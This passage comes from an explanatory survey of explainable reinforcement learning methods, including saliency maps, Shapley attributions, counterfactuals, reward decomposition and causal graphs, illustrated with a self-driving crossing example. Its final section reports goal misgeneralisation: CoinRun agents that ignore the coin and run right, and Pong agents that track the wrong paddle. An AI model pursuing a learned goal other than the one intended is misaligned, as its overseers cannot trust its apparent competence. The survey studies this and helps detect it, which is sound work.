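I′ is the same sequence of frames with the patch blurred in the last frame. A second map uses the change in the value estimate V instead. Scoring every fifth pixel in each direction of an 80 by 80 frame takes 256 runs of the network.

Blurring removes information about an object's exact position rather than the object itself. This works well for the ball in Pong, and it avoids the new edges and colours that grey squares introduce. Large objects are harder to obscure this way, since a lorry that fills half the image still looks like a lorry after a small patch of it is blurred.

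The squaring also discards the direction of the effect. If a wide blur completely hid each object in the crossing case, the lead vehicle would score ½ × 1.4² = 0.98 on the margin and the pedestrian ½ × 0.6² = 0.18. The map would correctly show that the lead vehicle matters more, but not that the two objects push the decision in opposite directions.

Greydanus and colleagues tested the method by giving agents a known input to depend on. They added "hint pixels" to the top of Atari game frames that encoded the move an expert agent would make, and trained one set of agents to copy the expert using these frames. Control agents got random values in the same pixels. Both sets reached human-level scores and played alike, but the maps for the first set highlighted the hint pixels. Then 31 students watched videos of one agent of each kind and were asked which had the more robust strategy. The control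 agent was chosen by 36 per cent after plain videos and by 58 per cent after seeing the maps.

The maps also helped debug weak agents. In Ms. Pac-Man, several partly trained agents responded to the corridors but not to the ghosts. This led the researchers to check the reward, which included no penalty for being caught by a ghost.

Other interpretations of the maps are less certain. A strong Pong agent, while lining up its winning shot, appeared to depend on its own paddle and hardly at all on the ball. Greydanus and colleagues inferred that it had learned a fixed routine against a predictable opponent. However, the blur affected only the latest frame, and the agent's recurrent memory may still have held the ball's position from earlier frames.

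### Effects on the chosen action only

Some inputs change the agent's estimate of how good its situation is without affecting which action it chooses. For example, a sign showing that the destination is near might raise the Q-values of braking and continuing by 2 each. The sign would stand out on a saliency map of the state value V. It would also stand out on a map from object saliency, an older method that covers whole objects with the background colour and records how much the chosen action's Q-value drops.

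Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, give a chess example. The program moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. Taking White's own queen off the board lowers the value of every move by about the same amount, so earlier methods mark the queen as important, though it plays no part in the trap. Taking off a certain black pawn makes a different bishop move better, and they mark the pawn too. SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution) corrects for both effects. It first converts the Q-values to relative preferences and measures how much the preference for the chosen action â drops when a feature changes the state from s to s′:

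$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

Adding the same amount to every Q-value leaves P unchanged, so the queen scores close to zero. To deal with the pawn, SARFA computes the same preferences among the remaining actions only, P_rem, and measures how far the removal shifts them with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they move apart. The final score S is the harmonic mean of the two parts, which is low if either part is low:

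$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}\big(P_{\text{rem}}(s')\,\|\,P_{\text{rem}}(s)\big)}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

The car at the crossing has only two actions, so the single alternative always has a share of 1 of the remaining preference, and K is also 1. Painting out the lead vehicle lowers the preference for continuing from 0.60 to 0.27, which gives S = 0.50. Painting out the pedestrian raises that preference from 0.60 to 0.73, which makes Δp negative. The score is meant to run from 0 to 1, so it has no sensible value for an input that counts against the chosen action. It also depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling them all leaves every decision unchanged but raises the lead vehicle's score to 0.73.

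In chess, removing a feature means taking a piece off the board, which usually leaves a position the program can evaluate. Some moves become illegal, so SARFA compares only those that are legal both before and after the removal. Puri and colleagues gave 40 club-level players 15 puzzles, some with a saliency map and some without.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
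| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Blur-based score | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Object saliency | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

The accompanying text describes the object saliency maps as marginally better than no map, which contradicts these figures. The other two maps differ clearly, but the study measures how good the maps are as hints. A chess puzzle has one correct move, and a map that highlights the pieces involved will help a player whether or not the program's choice depended on them. The program was Stockfish, which isn't a reinforcement learning agent.

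### Sharing the margin out with Shapley values

Removing one input at a time can miss inputs that duplicate each other. If either of two brake lights on the car ahead is enough to make the policy slow down, covering the left one changes nothing, nor does covering the right one, and both look irrelevant. The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, avoids this by trying every combination. With n features and v(C) for the output when only the features in C are known, feature i receives

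$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C\cup\{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

The Shapley value of feature i is the average change that revealing the feature makes, taken over all possible orders of revealing the features one at a time. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates this with a parliament in which three parties hold 49, 49 and 2 seats. Any two parties have a majority together, so each has one third of the power.

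Shapley values are the only attributions that meet four conditions. The features' shares add up to the difference between the output when all features are known and the output when none are. Features that always make the same difference to the output get the same share, and a feature that never makes a difference gets zero. If an output is a weighted sum of two other outputs, each feature's share is the same weighted sum of its shares for those two outputs.

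In the crossing, the pedestrian and the lead vehicle can appear in only two orders. The pedestrian raises the margin by 0.8 if it appears first (from 0.2 to 1.0) and by 0.6 if it appears second (from −1.0 to −0.4). The lead vehicle lowers the margin by 1.2 if it appears first and by 1.4 if it appears second.

$$\phi_{\text{pedestrian}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8 + 0.6) = +0.7, \qquad \phi_{\text{lead}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(-1.2 - 1.4) = -1.3$$

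The two shares add up to −0.6, the difference between the original margin of −0.4 and the margin of 0.2 with neither object visible. Removing each object once from the original image would have given +0.6 and −1.4, which add up to −0.8 rather than −0.6.

The network did register the pedestrian, which rules out one possible explanation for the failure. The pedestrian pushes the decision towards braking, but the lead vehicle pushes it almost twice as hard towards continuing, so the policy is following that vehicle.

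These numbers hold for objects painted over with empty road. Beechey and colleagues define an unknown feature differently. They average the policy's output over the states it actually visits that share the known features s_C:

$$v(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(S) \mid S_C = s_C\big]$$

Suppose vehicles ahead usually stop when there is a pedestrian in the car's experience. "Pedestrian known, lead vehicle unknown" would then mean averaging over scenes that mostly contain a stopping vehicle, so the pedestrian would get credit for part of that vehicle's influence. Under this definition, even a feature the policy never uses can get credit if it is correlated with one the policy does use. The alternative is to fill in the unknown features at random, regardless of the known ones. An unused feature then always gets zero credit, but the network has to evaluate impossible scenes, such as brake lights in the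 middle of an empty road, and its output for those scenes may mean little.

### Behaviour, outcome and prediction

SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning) also separates three things an attribution might explain: the probability of an action, the return the agent actually gets, and the return someone predicts. In the example, a vehicle navigates by road signs. The first sign points right and shows 10 miles, and the next points left and shows 2 miles. Each turn has a reward of -1 and arriving has a reward of 10, so the expected return is 8 at the first junction and 9 at the second. Turning left at the first junction would lead to the destination just as quickly, but a wrong turn at the second takes the vehicle off the map.

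| What the attribution explains | Share of each feature at the first sign | Share of each feature at the second sign |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour: probability of the turn taken | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Outcome: expected return | 0 | +2.5 |
| Prediction: estimated return | −0.25 | +0.25 |

Direction and distance get equal shares because either one identifies the junction on this route. At the first sign, they determine the turn but don't affect the return. They also lower the predicted return from the average of 8.5 to 8, because this sign appears only when the vehicle is far from its destination. If the vehicle followed the arrow and turned at random when it couldn't see one, direction would get all of the +0.5 credit for the first turn and distance would get none.

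The same separation changes the analysis at the crossing. Suppose the engineer hides an object from the network at step 40 but leaves it on the simulated road. The policy acts on the edited image, and the engineer uses the returns measured earlier, 4.0 for continuing and 6.0 for braking.

| What the attribution explains | Neither visible | Pedestrian only | Lead vehicle only | Both | Pedestrian's share | Lead vehicle's share |
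|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.2 | 1.0 | −1.0 | −0.4 | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| Probability of braking | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Measured return | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 | −2.0 |

Seeing the lead vehicle lowers the car's expected return by 2.0. The margin shows that the network also responds to the pedestrian. Because the pedestrian never changes the decision, an engineer who looked only at the action or the return would wrongly conclude that the network ignores the pedestrian.

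Beechey, Smith and Şimşek introduced an earlier version in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023). It included SVERL-P, which calculates how much each feature contributes to an agent's performance, using simulated runs to estimate the returns. Rachum and colleagues propose applying SVERL-P to a behaviour instead, such as the share of stored kerbside scenes in which the car brakes, but they haven't implemented this.

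### Approximating Shapley values

Two objects need four combinations, but 36 features need about 69 billion for every state. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore train networks to estimate the result. One network receives states in which an impossible value replaces some of the features, and learns to predict the policy's output anyway. Since it can't see the hidden features, the best it can do is predict the average over states that share the visible ones, which is the v(C) that SVERL needs. A second network learns to put out all the shares at once by minimising

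$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left|\,v(C) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in C}\hat\phi_i(s,a;\theta)\right|^2$$

A final correction spreads any remaining error evenly over the features so that the shares add up to the required total. Once trained, the second network computes the shares for any state in a single pass.

The FastSVERL method came close to the exact values in a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, with a mean squared error below 0.01. In versions with 24, 30 and 36 features, the last of which has at least 280 billion states, training settled after roughly the same number of updates, about 1.2 million for the first network and 0.7 to 0.8 million for the second. Nobody can compute the exact values for games of this size, so a low training error shows only that the second network matches the first, which may itself be wrong. In the small game,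 replacing the first network with a single randomly chosen matching state per update halved the training time and improved accuracy, because there was no first network whose errors could carry over.

Even 36 features is far fewer than the 6,400 pixels of a small Atari frame. For a camera image, an engineer would first have to group the pixels into objects, as in the crossing case. The explanation can't show the influence of anything left out of those groups. Beechey and Şimşek haven't yet tested whether their explanations help people.

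### Testing saliency maps by changing the game

People often go beyond the scores and read a saliency map as evidence of what an agent has learned. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) surveyed 90 papers that cited saliency methods and found 11 that used the maps to make claims about agents, 46 claims in all. In every claim, the researchers took a bright region to be something the agent was focusing on, and in 40 of them (87 per cent) they went on to explain the agent's behaviour. They tested only three of the claims with a further experiment. In one case, they suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they placed an extra pellet beside it, and the agent did not eat the pellet. Some of the other claims were impossible to test, such as one that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

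Atrey and colleagues recommend that such a claim state which object is bright on the map, what the agent has supposedly learned about it, and what behaviour results. One can then change the object and check whether the map changes as it should if the claim is true. Blurring pixels produces frames the game could never show, so they used ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers edit the game state and then draws the altered frame itself. They trained agents for Breakout and Amidar and applied gradient, blur and object saliency maps to each.

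In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and good agents are known for digging a tunnel through one side. The tunnel is bright on the maps, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at it. If so, the brightness should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways. But the brightness faded when the researchers shifted the bricks left and grew stronger when they shifted them right. Moving the ball and paddle along with the bricks didn't restore the pattern. Because the brightness depended on the tunnel's position, it can't be evidence of a general skill at aiming for tunnels. The experiment didn't measure where the agent aimed.

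In Amidar, a game resembling Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as bright on the saliency maps as the player's figure. The researchers hypothesized that the agent used the score to tell where it was on its route. To test this, they changed the displayed score in four ways: resetting it to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replacing it with a random number just as often, freezing it, and counting it down from 3,000. The changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, typically because it died early. Yet the score's brightness on the maps varied over time much as it normally did. For object saliency, the correlations between the change in reward and the change in brightness ranged from 0.04 to 0.27. These correlations are weak, and the paper is inconsistent about their significance: its text describes all but one as insignificant, but a table in the appendix lists p-values far below 0.05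 for three of the four. The maps correctly indicated that the score mattered to the agent, but they didn't show which changes to the score would harm its performance.

The third hypothesis was that Amidar's enemies become brighter on the saliency maps as they get closer, because the agent has learned to watch for nearby ones. Across 1,000 frames, object saliency showed no consistent relation between distance and brightness for the five enemies. The blur-based maps showed a weak one, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. But when the researchers moved the enemies nearer or further away, the correlations shrank to between −0.13 and 0.13, and for object saliency they were almost zero.

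The tests supported none of the three hypotheses. Atrey and colleagues chose them because the behaviour looked striking or was already well known, and tested them in two games with one training method. The result therefore isn't a general error rate for saliency maps, but it shows that a convincing interpretation of a map can be wrong. The researchers recommend using the maps to find hypotheses rather than to confirm them.

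Later work has mostly accepted this conclusion but continued to use the maps. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) compares four methods, whose perturbations include covering a patch, blurring it, and hiding many random regions at once. SARFA does not specify a perturbation, so two people who apply it to the same action can get different maps. Saulières still lists the blur-based maps as the typical way to show which features an action depended on.

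### Counterfactual states

A saliency map marks a region but doesn't show how it would have to change for the policy to act differently. A counterfactual state shows such a change. It is a version of the situation, as close to the original as possible, in which the policy chooses another action. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that counterfactual explanations had rarely been applied to reinforcement learning.

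The difficulty is that the smallest change to an image that flips the action may be a sprinkling of noise that no one can see. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, therefore search in the network's internal representation instead of the pixels. A(s) stands for the agent's own internal summary of the state, the numbers from which it picks its action. A second network, E_w, compresses this summary into a smaller space in which nearby points correspond to realistic summaries, and D_w converts points back. The program looks for the nearest point z at which the agent would choose the desired action a′:

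$$\min_z \left\lVert z - E_w(A(s)) \right\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_a \pi\big(D_w(z), a\big) = a'$$

Here π gives the probability of each action. A generator then draws the picture from the new action probabilities and a description of the original scene. Training removes everything from that description that indicates the agent's choice, so the generator can only show the new action by changing the relevant parts of the image. The pictures aren't always possible game states; one from the submarine game Seaquest contained two player submarines.

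Olson and colleagues asked 30 people to rate Space Invaders images from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real frames averaged 4.97 and generated ones 4.00. Another 60 people tried to tell a normal agent from a flawed one that couldn't see its own ship but scored about as well. They all first watched videos of both agents playing. Half then saw generated counterfactuals, and the other half saw the most similar real frame, out of 25 million, in which the agent had acted differently.

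| Explanation | Picked the flawed agent before | Picked the flawed agent after |
|---|---|---|
| Generated counterfactual | 17 of 30 (57%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| Most similar real frame | 19 of 30 (63%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |

With the generated images, 60 per cent also named the exact flaw, which none of them had done from the videos. The real frames probably confused people because even the closest match often differed in many ways at once. The drop from 63 to 47 per cent could still be due to chance (p = 0.14).

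This flaw suited the method particularly well because the ship was the one object that never moved in the flawed agent's counterfactuals, and participants only had to notice that. The researchers had also set the generator to make more visible changes for the flawed agent.

*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) gave people the harder task of working out the strategies of three Pac-Man agents, which they couldn't do just by spotting one object that an agent ignored. The agents were trained with different rewards. One played for the normal game's score, in which eating blue ghosts earns the most points, one was rewarded only for eating power pills, and one was rewarded for every step it survived.

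Their method borrows from programs that turn pictures of horses into pictures of zebras. It sorts recorded frames by the action the agent chose in them, and a generator G learns to convert a frame from one group to another. A second network judges whether the result looks like a real frame and which action it belongs to. To keep the changes small, the generator also has to be able to undo them:

$$L_{\text{rec}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left\lVert s - G\big(G(s,a'),a\big)\right\rVert_1\right]$$

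The method needs only recorded frames and actions, not access to the agent's internals. The generator therefore learns to change the second network's output rather than the agent's action, so an investigator has to run the agent on each new frame to check that its action changes. Huber and colleagues found that their frames changed the agent's action more reliably than those of Olson and colleagues, whose training doesn't directly require the generated frame to produce the new action. In the user study, the counterfactuals helped people understand the agents' strategies, but they didn't improve people's trust judgements or satisfaction.

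### A small change or a reachable one

In one of Huber and colleagues' examples, Pac-Man takes a detour to a pill, and the counterfactual shows that it would go straight there if a ghost were gone. The image barely changes, but the agent may be unable to make that ghost disappear. A state that the agent could reach within a second, however, may differ from the current one in almost every pixel. RACCER, a 2023 method, prioritizes reachability by searching through possible sequences of actions from the current state for a state that is few steps away, likely to result from those steps, and likely to lead to the desired action.

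To find out what caused a decision, an investigator should change as little of the input as possible, because if several things differ, it's unclear which one mattered. Explaining how the agent could have ended up acting differently instead requires a state it could have reached.

At the crossing, the engineer first deletes the lead vehicle from the simulator and renders the scene again, because painting over the vehicle could leave traces. The margin is then 1.0, so the car brakes. If the engineer deletes the pedestrian instead, the margin is −1.0 and the car continues. Only the first deletion changes the action. If the network had a memory, the engineer would also have to delete the vehicle from the earlier frames.

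The car could not have made the other vehicle vanish. It could have slowed down a few steps earlier until the vehicle was out of sight, but the pedestrian would also have moved by then, so the engineer couldn't tell which change made the car brake.

The deletion also doesn't prove that the car would brake for pedestrians whenever the road ahead is clear. The margin is still 0.2 with neither object present, so the car brakes at this crossing even when nobody is there. The pedestrian adds 0.8 to that margin, which might not be enough at a crossing where the policy favours driving on more strongly. To find out whether the car habitually follows the one ahead, the engineer can repeat the deletion in all of the 500 stored kerbside scenes that contain a lead vehicle and count how often the action changes from continuing to braking.

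## Finding which reward or goal the action served

The car brakes when the lead vehicle is removed from the scene, so its decision to drive on depended on that vehicle. The engineer still doesn't know which reward or goal driving on served. The reward function may be wrong and give more reward for driving on than for braking. The network's value estimate for driving on may be too high. Or the network may have learned a different goal, such as keeping up with the vehicle ahead, that earned just as much reward in training as the intended one.

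These faults look alike in an agent's behaviour, but measured returns help to tell them apart. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) points out that an agent with a badly specified reward scores highly on that reward, while an agent that has learned the wrong goal scores poorly on the reward it was trained with.

| Fault | Action that earns more when measured | Where the fault appears |
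|---|---|---|
| The reward function is wrong | The one the policy took | In training as well as in use |
| The value estimate is wrong | The one the policy rejected | Wherever the estimate is off, possibly in training too |
| The agent learned a different goal | The one the policy rejected | Only where that goal and the reward call for different actions |

In the crossing case, the rollouts favoured braking, which suggests that the reward function is not at fault. The engineer has to split the network's estimate of 6.4 for continuing into its parts to find out which one is wrong.

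### One Q-value for each kind of reward

Most reward functions are sums. A driving reward might add points for progress, deduct some for harsh braking and deduct 100 for a collision. Training normally uses only the total. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, keep the parts separate. The environment returns one reward R_c for each type c, and the network puts out one Q-value per type for each action:

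$$R(s,a) = \sum_c R_c(s,a), \qquad Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

The agent still chooses the action with the highest total. The parts add up correctly only if they all describe the same future behaviour, so the training rule first finds the best next action according to the total, then uses that action in the target for every part:

$$a^+ = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_c Q_c(s',a'), \qquad y_c = r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a^+)$$

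Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that each part converges to its correct value if the program stores Q-values in a table and keeps trying every action in every state. This guarantee doesn't extend to neural networks, but their network's parts came very close to the exact values in a small grid world.

An older method, the hybrid reward architecture, calculates each part's Q-value as if the agent's next action will be the best one for that part alone. In the same grid world, this made the agent stay directly below a treasure chest, walking into a wall until the episode ended. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode at once. The Q-value for gold was calculated as if the agent would later fetch some gold bars, and the Q-value for treasure as if it would later take the treasure, so waiting always looked better than doing either.

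### The crossing case, part by part

A reward difference explanation subtracts the parts for one action from those for another.

| Reward type | Q(continue) | Q(brake) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 9.0 | 7.0 | +2.0 |
| Comfort | 0 | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| Collision | −2.6 | 0 | −2.6 |
| Total | 6.4 | 6.0 | +0.4 |

With ten or more reward types, such a list becomes hard to read. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. If Δ_c is the difference for type c, the set is

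$$\text{MSX}^+ = \arg\min_{M} |M| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{c \in M} \Delta_c > d, \qquad d = \sum_{c:\,\Delta_c<0} |\Delta_c|$$

To find this set, one adds advantages from the largest down until their sum exceeds d. At the crossing, d is 2.6. Progress contributes only 2.0, but comfort brings the sum to 3.0, so the set contains both. The explanation also lists the fewest disadvantages needed to show that no advantage in the set could be left out. Without comfort, the advantages total 2.0, which is less than the collision term of 2.6.

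With only three reward types, the minimal explanation is as long as the full one. It does show that the car would have braked if braking carried no comfort penalty. The rollouts from step 40 also record each type of reward separately. Their averages match the network's predictions for progress and comfort, but the collision term for continuing averages −5.0, where the network predicted −2.6. With the correct term, braking scores 2.0 higher than continuing under the existing weights, so the error is in the value estimate, and reducing the comfort penalty would not fix it.

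As before, 100 rollouts are too few to be sure, because the confidence interval for the collision term includes the network's −2.6. With 1,000 rollouts and the same collision rate, the interval would exclude that value.

If the measured collision term had been −2.6, the network's estimate would have been correct and the fault would have been in the reward function, because continuing would have earned more than braking despite hitting someone in 26 of 1,000 runs. The collision penalty would then have needed to exceed about 115 for braking to earn more.

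### Checking the parts during development

MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used the same comparison of predicted and measured parts to debug an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. Most of the agent's predictions were accurate, but its prediction of the landing reward stayed flat after touchdown. The simulator waited many steps before giving that reward, and the agent's observations didn't change during the wait, so nothing in the network's input indicated how close the reward was. The researchers added an input showing how long the craft had been still, and the prediction improved.

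Some errors are visible without any measurement. Juozapaitis and colleagues found large positive Q-values for penalties, which can never be positive. They traced the error to the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. It had produced small positive values early in training, which grew as later targets were calculated from them. The error would have been very hard to notice if the Q-values had been combined into a single total.

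Even a large part doesn't affect the decision if it is equally large for every action. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore measure each part's influence, which is how far the preferred action would shift without that part. In a walking task, the penalty for falling had the most influence early in training, and the robot tended to stand still. When the researchers started that penalty at a hundredth of its normal weight and raised it gradually, the robot made more progress early on.

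The method requires a reward that is a weighted sum of meaningful parts. If the code returns only their total, a language model can rewrite the reward function to return each part separately, as in *TalkToAgent* (2025). The Q-values describe only the current policy, so they don't predict what the car would do after retraining with new weights. MacGlashan and colleagues add that the link between predictions and decisions is weaker in methods that train the policy on measured returns rather than on Q-values.

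### Do reward bars help people?

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested reward decomposition on 124 people with no training in AI. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it had to attack one of four objects at each of 14 decision points. They predicted each choice, then saw what the agent did. Along with the action, one group saw saliency maps, one saw bars showing the predicted reward for each of six reward types, one saw both, and a control group saw neither. At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

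People who saw both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group (p = 0.005), but people who saw only one did not. With the groups pooled, people with reward bars did better than people without them (p = 0.012), while the effect of the saliency maps was weaker (p = 0.086).

Predictions did not improve in the same way. Accuracy depended mostly on the situation, and people who saw both explanations did worst at three decision points. They also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

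The agent's values contained an unplanned error: they predicted heavy penalties for damaging friendly units, even when the agent was attacking enemies. Its training rule, SARSA, calculates values for a policy that sometimes explores at random, and random moves had hit friendly units. The finished agent no longer explored, so the predicted penalties were wrong. Only 8 of the 124 participants pointed this out, and all 8 had seen reward bars. The bars made the error visible, but most people overlooked it, so comparing each part of the predicted value with measured returns is a more reliable check.

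*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) combined reward bars with HIGHLIGHTS clips in two user studies. The bars were generally more useful than the clips for identifying an agent's priorities, but the clips helped further when the agent's preferences differed only slightly.

### Splitting the reward by time

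Two actions can have similar Q-values but lead to very different futures. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, the Q-value is 3.26 for the chest and 3.52 for the coins. Splitting these by time step gives (0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26) for the chest and (0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81) for the coins. Both paths are worth 4 points before discounting, so the drone prefers the coins only because they come sooner.

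Towers and colleagues get such a list from a network by giving it one output for each of the next N rewards and one for everything after that. The target for each output comes from the previous output at the next state, since a reward five steps away now will be four steps away then. They retrained existing DQN agents for three Atari games this way. The new agents scored about as well as the old ones, and training ran about 10 per cent slower. In Space Invaders, the agent predicted a reward every eight or nine steps, which fits how often it can shoot. But the retrained agent is a new network, so its predictions may differ from those of the policy that failed.

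*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) leaves the policy unchanged and trains separate predictors to estimate the probability of chosen events at each future step. In its example, a taxi can get stuck in traffic and run out of fuel. The taxi usually heads straight for the passenger when it has 10 units of fuel, but refuels first when it has 9. The predictors also show that the taxi with 10 units risks running out around step 10. A designer could reduce that risk by raising the penalty for running out of fuel.

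The predictors were very accurate on average, but their largest errors in the probability of running out of fuel, averaged over ten training runs, were 0.17 for actions the policy chose and 0.34 for actions it rejected. Someone investigating a rare accident may well be looking at a state where the error is that large.

These predictors learn from what happens under the policy, so they don't show what the policy's own network predicts. At the crossing, an accurate predictor would give a 5 per cent chance of collision after continuing, which is an expected penalty of 5.0. Comparing this with the network's estimate of 2.6 would reveal the error without new rollouts.

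### Causal chains

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) uses an action influence model to explain how an action is supposed to bring about its expected rewards, which a list of those rewards doesn't explain. The model is a graph whose nodes are quantities, such as the number of barracks, and whose arrows show which quantities affect which others under a given action. A person draws the graph. During training, the program uses the agent's recorded steps to fit an equation for each arrow or group of arrows that predicts the affected quantity from its causes.

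In a version of the strategy game StarCraft II, when someone asks why the agent built a supply depot, the program follows the arrows from that action to the rewards. More depots allow more units, which destroy more enemy units and buildings. When the chain is longer, the answer includes only the quantity the action changes, the quantities directly before the rewards, and the rewards.

If someone asks why the agent did not build barracks, the program uses the equations to calculate a situation in which barracks would have been the right choice. It then reports only what differs from the real situation. The agent has one supply depot and the calculated situation has three, so the answer is that the agent needs more supply depots to destroy more units and buildings.

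Madumal and colleagues showed StarCraft II agents and explanations to 120 people. People predicted the agents' actions better and were more satisfied with causal explanations than with two other kinds. The effect on trust was not statistically significant.

The graph's design requires these chains to end in a reward. If the agent had built the depot out of a habit that no longer served any purpose, the program would still have explained it as a step towards destroying enemy units. Even when an action influence model shows how an action could serve the intended goal, the agent may not have been pursuing that goal.

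### Learning the graph from data

Drawing the graph by hand requires someone who already knows the causes. According to *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026), an earlier method by Yu and colleagues (2023) finds the arrows with statistical independence tests, which become very slow when there are many variables. CausalXRL replaces these tests, but experts still choose the variables, such as the number of units of each type in a strategy game. For every pair of variables, the program fits a model that predicts changes in one from the other, the supposed cause, and all the rest. It then raises the supposed cause while holding the rest fixed, and draws an arrow if at least 97.5 per cent of the model's estimates of the effect have the same sign.

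Zhang and colleagues checked whether the graphs could predict the agents' actions.

| Environment | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | 85.1% | 88.7% |
| PongDuel (two-player Pong) | 88.3% | 90.2% |
| MicroRTS-Lite (strategy game) | 80.3% | 86.0% |

The graphs did better in all but the simplest task, and building one took at most half a second, compared with up to 23 seconds for a method based on independence tests. In a study that Zhang and colleagues call exploratory, eight experienced strategy players correctly predicted what would happen next in 8 of 8 cases with the causal graph and in 4 of 8 without it. If the 16 answers are treated as independent, a difference this large could be due to chance (p = 0.08 on Fisher's test).

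Good predictions don't prove that the arrows are causal. CausalXRL assumes that the chosen variables include everything that affects both a cause and its supposed effect. Suppose a car brakes only for red lights, and pedestrians cross mostly when the light is red. If the graph has no variable for the light, the program will draw an arrow from pedestrians to braking. The arrow will predict braking well until someone crosses on green. The recorded games may also lack some combinations of variables, so the model's predictions for those combinations are guesses. An arrow can also reflect a rule of the game instead of a decision by the agent, as when barracks lead to more soldiers.

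Zhang and colleagues state that their graphs describe the policy's behaviour, not the network's internal reasoning. An engineer with a simulator can test an arrow by changing the supposed cause and running the policy again. Zhang and colleagues did this for one arrow in one game, and the result agreed with the graph.

### Goals that match the reward only in training

Langosco and colleagues studied goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. The researchers used PPO to train agents on 100,000 different levels, with the coin always against the wall at the far right, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided the obstacles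 but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

No test on the original levels could have revealed this. Going right and going for the coin led to the same actions and the same reward there, so the agent's score was high and its value estimates could be accurate. Splitting the reward into parts wouldn't have helped either, since the coin was the only source of reward and would have received credit for every move. The two goals lead to different actions only when someone moves the coin. Similarly, Pong agents that watched the opponent's paddle instead of the ball appeared normal until researchers changed the game.

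Even then, the behaviour fits more than one goal. The agents might have learned to reach the wall or simply to go right, so the researchers made the end wall passable. All 114 times an agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right. Yet the critic, PPO's value network, gave its highest values just before the wall, and a coin's presence made no discernible difference to these values. An engineer who had inferred the agent's goal from its critic would have concluded that the goal was to reach the wall.

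Another experiment shows that the intended goal may be ambiguous. Agents learned to reach a yellow line in a maze, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. That is a fault only if the designer cared about the shape rather than the colour, and the training reward didn't specify which mattered.

Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test to distinguish a wrong goal from plain incompetence. It compares how probable a trajectory τ is under a mixture of goal-seeking agents and under a mixture of "devices", which are fixed rules without a goal:

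$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

The η terms are the prior probabilities of each reward function R and each device d. A policy shows goal misgeneralisation when its reward is low but p_agt is higher than p_dev. In a small grid world, the test put the probability of goal-seeking at 99.99 per cent for a policy that reliably walked to the wrong square, and at 7 per cent for one that got lost. The calculation quickly becomes impossible as environments get larger.

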